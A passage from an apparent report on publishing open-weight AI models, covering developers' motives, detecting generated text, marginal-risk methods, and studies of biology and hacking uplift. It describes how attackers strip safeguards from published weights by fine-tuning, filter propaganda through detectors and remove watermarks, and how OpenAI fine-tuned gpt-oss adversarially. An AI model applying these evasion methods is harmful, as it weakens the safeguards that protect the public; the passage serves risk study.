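| Mistral Large 2 | Research and other non-commercial use; businesses must pay |
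| Muse Spark Open | Separate agreement for companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue that sell access to it |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Separate agreement for hosts above $20 million a year; very large products must display its name |

Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describe terms that are meant to keep cloud companies from renting out access to Meta's and Moonshot's models without paying the developer. Few people own a computer that can hold a trillion weights, so most customers rent access from a cloud company. A hospital or university can still run either model for itself at no charge.

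Moonshot also removed cybersecurity material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to hackers. By the company's own figures, this reduced the share of problems the model solved on one hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%.

### Do companies publish because they are behind?

A company with the best model can charge for access, and it would lose much of that income by publishing the weights. A company that is behind has less to lose, and publishing can attract programmers, bring in free improvements and force the leaders to cut their prices. If companies decide mainly on this basis, we would expect them to publish when they are behind and stop when they catch up.

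Stability AI, Mistral in 2023, DeepSeek, and Meta in 2023 and 2024 all published models while trying to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full when it had no product to protect, closed its models when it was ahead, and released gpt-oss after a competitor's free model had embarrassed it. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026), Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, said of Ergo that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model, "so we decided to plug that hole".

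Other cases don't fit the pattern of developers publishing when they are behind and withholding when they lead. EleutherAI and BigScience published while far behind, but they had no product to promote, and their stated scientific motives are the most believable. Google led the field when it published BERT and T5. Meta was further behind after Llama 4 than before, yet it kept its next model closed. Mistral withheld its best model in 2024 while trailing OpenAI, and Amazon, also behind, sold closed models for years before it tried publishing.

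What a company sells explains more of these decisions than its rank does. Google did not sell language models in 2018, so it lost little by publishing BERT. Amazon rents out computers and makes chips, and both become more valuable when customers have a good free model to run on them. Mistral sells models, but many of its customers want to avoid depending on American suppliers. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes Mistral's pitch to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. Only having the weights on their own computers fully removes that fear. Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it was considering selling access to it. Even large developers that sell their best models can publish weaker ones without losing much, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Google with Gemma.

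Zuckerberg applied his stated principle about concentrated power only when it suited Meta's business, so it is a poor guide to what the company will publish next. He may well believe the principle even though he also had a commercial motive.

DeepSeek may soon find it harder to keep giving its models away. In October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion from investors, with support from the Chinese internet company Tencent (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). A hedge fund's owner could decide to give the models away, but outside investors who put in that much money will expect DeepSeek to earn money from them.

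## Does publishing a model help attackers or defenders more?

Anyone can download a published model. A propagandist can use a text generator to write fake news, and a researcher can use the same generator to learn how to recognise it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) borrowed the term "offence-defence balance" from the study of war to compare the help a publication gives to people who would do harm with the help it gives to people who would prevent it. AI researchers began arguing about that balance within days of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

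### Photoshop and the fake crowd

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher who also edited an online magazine about AI, asked OpenAI to publish the full model. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked videos. Knowing about a destructive technology does not protect anyone from its effects, but Zhang argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. He wanted tight controls on the most dangerous destructive technologies and as much publicity as possible for deceptive ones.

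Zhang's main example was Photoshop. Stalin had his executed enemies removed from photographs when few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let high-school students do the same, but society came to little harm, which Zhang attributed to everybody knowing about it. He expected readers to grow sceptical of generated text in the same way. He accepted that a developer might wait briefly before releasing the code for an especially dangerous deceptive tool, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one.

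Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient in March with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He pointed out that people mostly use pictures to back up what they say in words. They can learn not to treat a photograph as proof, but they have no substitute for language for telling one another about the world.

Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, the faking of public support for a cause. When somebody flooded America's communications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the comments were easy to recognise because they followed nearly the same template. Paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive. With GPT-2, one person could produce any number of short, varied comments for almost nothing.

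If he was right, scepticism offers little protection. A reader who doubts every comment under an article still can't tell whether most people hold that opinion, and if she ignores all the comments, she ignores the real people too. Zelikman considered several remedies and disliked them all. Websites could verify every user's identity, but that would threaten anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, but that would leave them in echo chambers. Sites could also require longer posts, since GPT-2 tended to contradict itself at length, but few people want to write long comments, and better models would soon write them without contradicting themselves.

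Some evidence supports Zhang's view that people can learn. Solaiman and colleagues describe a study in which paid online workers did no better than chance at telling machine-written passages from human ones, while university students who had first gone through examples together did much better. But those students knew they were looking for machine-written text. In October 2019, eight months after newspapers around the world had covered GPT-2, the people who rated its North Korean ship stories were judging only how credible the stories were, and none of them wrote that a machine might be the author. News coverage apparently prepared people less well than practice with examples did.

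Another weakness of the Photoshop comparison is that people can know photographs are sometimes fake without knowing which ones are. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people who have to be suspicious of everything may also stop believing things that are true. And Stalin controlled the newspapers and the police, so he would probably have stayed in power even if every Russian had understood retouching.

Zelikman exaggerated in the other direction when he called short generated comments "practically undetectable". A fake crowd needs accounts as well as text, and GPT-2 supplies only the text. Solaiman and colleagues explain that websites look for abuse in metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address, how fast each one writes and who is connected to whom. These checks work equally well whether a person or a program wrote the words. Zelikman also admitted that governments and large companies,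 which had the most to gain from astroturfing, could build their own GPT-2, and he expected a copy to appear online within months. He hoped to gain some time for lawmakers to act.

I think most readers would agree that he had the better argument about awareness, but he underrated the defences that don't depend on reading the text.

### Using Grover to catch Grover

If readers can't recognise generated text, perhaps software can. Zellers and colleagues built Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news generator, to test this. They used threat modelling, a computer security practice in which researchers work out what an attacker could do so that they can prepare for it.

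Grover's developers collected 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites, published between December 2016 and March 2019, and kept articles from April 2019 for testing. During training they often left out details such as the headline or the author, so that Grover learned to use whatever details it had and fill in missing ones. After writing an article for the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it could also invent an author and improve the headline.

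Paid workers rated 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, Grover's imitations of it, propaganda from real websites, and Grover's versions of that propaganda. Three people read each article. They rated real news above Grover's imitations, but rated Grover's propaganda slightly above the human originals for trustworthiness. They were asked whether each article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. Grover had therefore learned to sound like a newspaper, but the ratings don't show whether readers would have believed its claims about vaccines.

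The team then adapted several language models into detectors. It trained each one on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested it on 8,000 others, half of each kind. The table gives the results against the largest Grover generator, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Weights | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, middle size | 355 million | 79.5% |
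| GPT-2, second smallest | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, large | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, a much simpler program | 11 million | 63.8% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover itself was the best defence against Grover, and that researchers should therefore publish strong generators. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers added that a serious propagandist could afford to train a bigger model than Grover, so secrecy would mainly hold back people working on defences.

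Detection works because of how these programs choose words. A generator that could pick any word would sometimes pick an absurd one and start producing nonsense, so programmers usually exclude the least likely words. In the ratings experiment, Grover chose only from the most likely words that together made up 96% of the probability at each step. People don't follow such a rule. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of falling within that range, the chance that all 500 words of an article do so is 0.96 to the power of 500, or about one in 700 million. An article with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious. For a 20-word comment the chance is 44%, so the absence of unlikely words proves almost nothing, which makes the short comments that worried Zelikman the hardest kind of text to check.

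Researchers at Harvard and a laboratory run by MIT and IBM had already tried a similar idea by March 2019. MIT Technology Review's *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it* (2019) explains that if a language model can easily predict most of the words in a passage, a language model probably wrote it. The researchers' tool, GLTR, highlighted the predictable words. Untrained people recognised generated text 72% of the time with the tool, up from 54% without it.

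Defenders do gain something from a published generator, but the Grover results support publication less strongly than Zellers and colleagues suggested. The largest Grover beat BERT and GPT-2 partly because it was over four times their size. Among the detectors with about 350 million weights, Grover led GPT-2 by only 9.4 points and BERT by 11.5. The middle-sized Grover caught a generator of its own size 91% of the time but did much worse against the largest one. A propagandist who trained a bigger model than the defenders had would have the same advantage.

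The detectors were also trained on thousands of articles by the generator they were meant to detect, but a website facing a new propagandist might have only a few dozen. With so few, the detector did no better than guessing. Adding articles by the middle-sized Grover to its training data raised its accuracy to about 78%. This is probably the paper's best evidence for publishing generators, because a defender with a similar model can produce as many training examples as it needs.

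OpenAI's research suggested that defenders may not need the generator itself to detect its output. OpenAI built its detector from RoBERTa, a model that fills gaps in text and is poorly suited to writing it. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's writing more reliably than a GPT-2 model of the same size, contrary to what the Grover team would have predicted. Training RoBERTa to do this required examples of GPT-2's output, but a developer can publish those without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did in May 2019.

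### Will anybody use the detector?

A propagandist who can download the detector can run every article through it and post only the ones that pass. Grover's developers tried this and found that the surviving articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on. When OpenAI released its own detector, it said the release would help adversaries evade detection as well as help researchers. Fine-tuning a model can also make its text harder to detect. After the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on extremist writing, Grover missed most of what it produced.

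Somebody also has to run the detector. Shevlane asks whether websites would pay to check everything their users write, and whether users would accept it. When he raised this, Zellers agreed that detectors were not the "be-all and end-all", because platforms have to adopt them and the public has to care whether its news is real.

Shevlane also asked Zellers why giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world more dangerous, if giving it a generator and a detector makes the world safer. Zellers answered that he would give the machine guns to researchers, who could work on better defences. Shevlane thought this assumed that examining the inside of a gun would give researchers some clue about how to stop bullets. A researcher at another laboratory similarly doubted that the world would have good defences against nuclear weapons if everyone had received the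 technology early.

The comparison is a little unfair to Zellers, since his team did find useful clues inside the generator, and later researchers found more. Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* describes a method that makes about 100 small changes to a passage and uses a language model to calculate the probability of each version. Changes to human writing are about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it, whereas changes to the model's own writing tend to lower it, because the model had already selected high-probability words. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate these probabilities, and a developer could also supply them through an API.

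### 590 flags, 95 of them right

OpenAI's detector was correct about 95% of the time, but on a website where few posts are written by AI, most of the posts it flagged would be the work of people.

If 1% of 10,000 posts are synthetic, and the detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones, it will flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones. Only 16% of its flags would be correct, and a moderator who deleted every flagged post would delete about five human posts for each synthetic one.

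The proportion of the detector's flags that are correct is *sc* / (*sc* + (1 − *s*)*w*), where *s* is the share of posts that are synthetic, *c* is the share of synthetic posts it catches, and *w* is the share of other posts it wrongly flags. The next table keeps synthetic posts at 1% and assumes that the detector is equally accurate on synthetic and other posts.

| Accuracy | Synthetic posts caught, of 100 | Human posts flagged, of 9,900 | Flags that are correct |
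|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

This is why OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while the methods of August 2019 only reached the low to mid-90s. The difficulty didn't show up in laboratory tests because half of the articles in them were synthetic. If half of the articles on a website were synthetic, 95% of those flagged by the 95% detector would be too.

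The rates in the example are assumptions, but real detectors have done worse. OpenAI later released a public tool for detecting AI text, then withdrew it because it was too inaccurate. According to The Decoder, it wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, which would be 891 of the 9,900 human posts in the example. At least one company now claims to detect over 99% of the newest commercial models' output, but a website would also need to know how often such a tool wrongly flags human writing.

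Moderators can partly overcome this by judging accounts instead of posts. The Middlebury team found that Grover hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's, even though it missed most of the fine-tuned text. Suppose it wrongly flags one human post in 1,000 and catches only 2% of a propagandist's posts. An account with 500 human posts would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one flag, while a propagandist's account of the same size would get around ten flags. This works much better against somebody who posts a lot from a few accounts than against somebody who spreads the posts over hundreds.

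Developers can also mark a model's output by slightly changing which words it picks, leaving a statistical pattern that their software can recognise. OpenAI had built such a watermark for ChatGPT but had not released it by August 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that the company thought the watermark would be "trivial" to evade, for instance by having another model rewrite the text, and worried that it could be unfair to some groups of users. Watermarks are even easier to evade when the model is published, because whoever runs the model can turn the watermark off.

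### Patches, viruses and master keys

Much of the 2019 argument for publication came from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker, wait for a fix and then make the flaw public. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that GPT-2 wasn't dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, he accepted that such models posed dangers but argued, citing computer security, that the dangers were a reason to release them. OpenAI had also borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security to describe its own policy.

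Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the comparison holds, starting with how much publication helps attackers. It helps them less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, or if they lack the skill or equipment to use it. The people who gain most are capable enough to use the research but not to produce it. A new idea in a paper is most useful to experts, while a model's weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train one.

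Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing anyway. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is reasonable for a conference or professional body writing rules, but a single laboratory still has to consider what its competitors will do. If none of them follows the rule, withholding a model has drawbacks and prevents very little.

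How much publication helps defenders also depends on what they would have known without it. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and might well discover a new way of faking posts by itself, so publishing one may teach it little. The benefit then depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

These last points favor publishing software flaws. A programmer can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair removes it completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, which makes secrecy less useful.

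In other fields, publication helps defenders less. Scientists have no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV, so instructions for making a new virus could help an attacker without giving anyone else a way to respond. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would be even worse for defenders, because it doesn't help with protective measures such as building bomb shelters.

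Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are hard to fix, more like flaws in physical locks than flaws in software, because AI often imitates people and so exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls.

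They tentatively conclude that publication will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often in AI than in computer security. They measured nothing and left out the non-security benefits of publishing, so their conclusion isn't an argument for secrecy in general. But it does show that Socher and others couldn't simply assume that the lesson of software applied to AI.

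### When the model finds the flaws

Since then, leading models have become able to find software flaws on their own, which brings the debate back to software security, where openness has worked best. Google's Gemini 4 Argon found a flaw in hospital software that other models had missed. Such flaws can usually be repaired, so defenders should fare better with this use of AI than with fake voices.

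Publishing a model that finds flaws is different from publishing a flaw, however. A researcher who has found one flaw knows whom to warn, but a developer about to publish a model's weights can't warn every company concerned, because it doesn't know every flaw that people will find with the model. It can only let defenders use the model first and hope they look where the flaws are. Google gave defenders thirteen days of early access to Argon, whose weights it was keeping private.

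Shevlane and Dafoe noted that people with very little skill can exploit some flaws once somebody else has written the code. A capable model could write that code for them, which changes who benefits from publication. If they have the model's weights, nobody can cut off their access by closing an account.

Defenders have advantages too. A software company can search its own source code for flaws before it sells a program, while an intruder may have only the finished product. With published weights, a small company or a volunteer project can do the same search without paying for an API or showing its code to a rival. But an intruder needs only one serious flaw that these defenders have not repaired.

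Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how fast repairs reach the people who need them. Publishing a model may well make a website safer if its owner can install a repair the same afternoon, but an owner who never updates old machines is exposed to the attacks and doesn't benefit from the repairs.

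## How much harm do published weights add?

People sent fraudulent emails and faked photographs long before anyone published an AI model, and some criminals now use closed models for the same purposes. A fraudster who uses a downloaded model might have managed just as well with a rival company's chatbot, so his using it doesn't show that the developer caused the fraud by publishing it. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore needs to estimate the marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with the published model than without it.

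Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for assessing this added harm in 2024, partly because researchers were reaching opposite conclusions from the same facts. Some had shown that a published language model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both claims were true, but the first is weak evidence of the effect of publishing a model unless the model's information is compared with what is already available.

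### Phishing in six steps

The method adapts threat modelling, the computer security practice that the Grover team had also used. It has six steps, shown here for phishing emails:

1. Name the threat: who would send the emails, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A lone fraudster and a government's hackers work differently.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Phishing was common before anyone could download a language model.
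3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences. A filter that recognises a fraudulent email may work equally well whether a person or a program wrote it. An analyst who compares an open model with a closed one also has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work, instead of assuming that they do.
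5. Ask how easily people could build new defences against whatever risk is left. AI may help with this too.
6. State the assumptions, for instance about how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, against this list and found six incomplete. They found no evidence for the fourth step in the studies of phishing, hacking, disinformation and bioweapons. They explained that the studies could not be used to show that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make them wrong. Some of the people who wrote the assessment worked for Hugging Face, EleutherAI or Meta, which all published or hosted open models, so they had an interest in asking for a high standard of proof, but the standard is still reasonable.

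### A thousand attackers

Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but their method amounts to treating marginal risk as the expected harm if the developer publishes the model, after defences have responded, minus the expected harm if it does not. Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a certain crime in a normal year and 2% succeed, so there are 20 victims. A published model raises the success rate to 3%, which would mean 30 victims, but the police and software companies learn to block half of the ten extra crimes. That leaves 25 victims, five more than without the release. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

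| What happens | Attempts | Successes before new defences | Blocked by new defences | Victims | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 | n/a |
| Release, as in the example | 1,000 | 30 | 5 | 25 | +5 |
| The free model also attracts 400 new attackers | 1,400 | 42 | 11 | 31 | +11 |
| Defenders respond by blocking half of all attacks | 1,000 | 30 | 15 | 15 | −5 |

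In the last row, the release makes people safer, but only if it caused defenders to improve. If they would have built the same defence anyway, the release would again have added five victims, raising the total from 10 to 15.

The calculation also depends on how much each victim suffers. Five more stolen passwords might be acceptable if millions of people find the model useful, but five more epidemics would not. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

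### Twenty small steps

Suppose every developer compares its model only with the last one published, as OpenAI did with the largest GPT-2, and publishes it if it would add no more than five victims a year. If there are 20 victims a year at the start and each release adds five, there will be 120 a year after 20 releases, six times as many, even though every developer followed the rule.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this way of deciding a "slippery slope". They consider it especially bad for open weights, because a company can quickly switch off a closed model, but not an open one, if it turns out to add too much risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to a frog staying in slowly heating water.

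That report also contains the usual reply, which is to set a tolerable level of total risk before comparing models. With a limit of 40 victims, developers could make four of the releases in the example but not the fifth. This answers the objection in principle, but nobody can count the victims of a crime that has not happened, and a developer that obeys the limit achieves little if a competitor publishes an equivalent model anyway.

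A fixed limit also needs revising as defences change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, tie the limit to how much harm a society can absorb, so a model that was too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable after hospitals had repaired their software. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which publishes the GLM models. They advise developers to review periodically whether releases that were acceptable individually have become unacceptable in combination.

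### What happened to the fake news?

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it expected misuse to become more likely if generated text became more reliable and coherent. Generated text has improved enormously since then. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI-generated content can now influence people in experiments as effectively as human-written content. Criminals also use AI-generated material for scams, fraud and blackmail. Bengio and colleagues consider these harms well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

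OpenAI was right that people would use language models to deceive one another. The evidence doesn't show how much of this depended on published weights. A propagandist who wants a persuasive article about a trade dispute can usually get one from a closed chatbot, because the request looks like one from a student or a journalist. Published weights are more useful to someone who needs a million articles without a company noticing and closing the account.

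Investigators are also more likely to discover misuse of closed models, because the developers can search their customers' requests for it. If most known cases involve closed models, that may be only because their misuse is easier to detect.

### Sexual images

The clearest evidence of added harm concerns fake sexual pictures of real people. People had made these with Photoshop for years, and in 2020 researchers reported that a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The risk was already high before Stability AI published Stable Diffusion in 2022.

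Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless judged that open image models added considerably to it. With the weights, someone can fine-tune a model to produce pictures of one particular person, such as a classmate. Once someone with some skill has done this and shared the result, people with no skill can use it, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. A company that runs a closed image generator can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which this use of open models caused demonstrable harm.

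In the worked example, open image models increased both the number of attackers and their rate of success. Defenders have few good responses. Social media companies can remove the pictures, and the non-profit Stop NCII helps them coordinate this, but people also share the pictures through encrypted messages and anonymous sites. Courts can punish those who make the pictures if the police can identify them. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models and recommended acting against versions tailored for this purpose. They also warned that generated images of child sexual abuse might overwhelm the police, who have to work out which pictures show a real child in danger.

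This misuse differs in two ways from most of the others that people feared. The picture itself does the harm, so the offender needs no laboratory, accomplices or further skill. The downloadable models were also already good enough in 2022, so later improvements in closed models' safeguards did not take the tool away from people who had downloaded it.

### Novices in a virus laboratory

A biological attack, by contrast, requires much more than information. Two studies in 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for such an attack, compared with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues added that information may not be the main obstacle.

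*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, attempting five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use language models.

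The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better at some of the work. Of that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22. The researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They planned this combined analysis only after seeing how few people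 had finished, which is a reason to treat it cautiously.

The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and chemicals to use, and novices could not tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Yet language models were already doing very well on written tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the best open and closed models of the time scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on one test of practical laboratory knowledge. A developer that relied on that test alone could have greatly overestimated how much its model would help a beginner.

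The trial compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. But the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off, so the models participants used were closer to unguarded open models than the public versions were. The best open models have since overtaken those in the trial, so the result is reassuring about what a beginner could have done with an open model in late 2025, but not about the models of late 2026. It also does not cover a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new closed models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices.

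### OpenAI tries to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could do with the larger one. Developers of earlier open models had mostly measured how often the model refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to the danger because people with the weights can remove the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking.

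The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model to answer every request and to search the web well. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed programs to find hidden text, then tested it on harder exercises it had not seen. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

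The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology.

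OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. Such an error would make the conclusion safer. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and an attacker with better training data might have made gpt-oss more capable of harm.

The model was much weaker at hacking. It scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a whole network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest exercises to solve three-quarters of them. Most of its failures had little to do with computer security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising ideas.

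These weaknesses were temporary, since developers were working hard to make models better at all long tasks. Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying only on marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually raise the risk to a dangerous level even if no single release stood out. They thought even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at the same rate.

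### Hacking after 2025

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws as low. They knew of no case in which a criminal had done so successfully, and both attackers and defenders had used automatic tools to find flaws for years. They also doubted that closed models offered much protection, because security experts routinely search for flaws and a company can't easily tell which of its customers are criminals.

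They stated the assumptions behind this rating, as their sixth step required. Two were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both now look doubtful, because open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking and the leading closed models can find serious flaws by themselves.

Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks, including those by groups linked to governments. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses, so it is a better guide to the misuse of closed models than of open ones. The marginal risk of publishing a strong hacking model is probably higher than it was in 2024, but the known attacks don't show by how much.

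The added harm also depends on who can run the model. The largest open models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect well-funded groups to gain the most from them directly. But such a group could remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which people with little technical skill could then use through ordinary software. Websites such as Hugging Face can delete these versions, but this deters only casual users.

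### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer might avoid the problem of removable safeguards by never training the model on dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with models of 6.9 billion weights. They listed terms that appear in texts on dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the training data. In a gentler version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

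The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI and AISI, then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the filtered models had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than guessing. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The more important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. Further training had usually defeated earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models still had much less of that knowledge than an unfiltered one. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid a rival method, did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

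This is the best result so far for a safeguard inside published weights, but it has limits. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a government could use far more computing power. The models were also tiny compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro or Muse Spark Open. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the model could use it. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right text could simply read it. An expert could, but a novice might need the model to explain it.

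OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the remaining text was evidently enough for the model to do about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount.

Filtering probably works best for specialised facts that few honest users need. Hacking ability is harder to remove because it relies on programming, which every developer wants its model to do well. That may be why Moonshot's filtering had so little effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to leave out.

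### How much testing is enough?

Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of publishing may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk people will tolerate. They want developers to test stronger models as they would test closed ones, and then to test versions altered to do harm.

Tse and colleagues recommend basing the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model well behind them would get simple checks, one about equal would get standard tests, and one ahead would get the most thorough testing, with outside auditors. This saves effort on models that add little harm. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model well behind them in 2028 may be more dangerous than anything that existed in 2026.

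Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows how a developer can gather evidence before giving up control. The company said the model's abilities could be used for both good and harm. It first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Z.AI widened access to the same model at each stage, so its partners could test the exact model it later published.

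## What do published weights make possible?

The test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for harm also works for benefits. A benefit counts in favour of publishing weights only if people could not have got it from a cheap website or an API. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter gains nothing from downloading the model, because a free website works equally well.

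### What researchers do with a model

Scientists have the best-documented need for weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned at least one of eight open model families, including GPT-2 and Llama. In 258 of them, researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. In almost all of the 137 papers they examined that used closed models such as GPT-4, researchers only sent the model prompts and studied its answers.

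| Use | What the researcher does | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model for a particular task | 67% | In a limited way |
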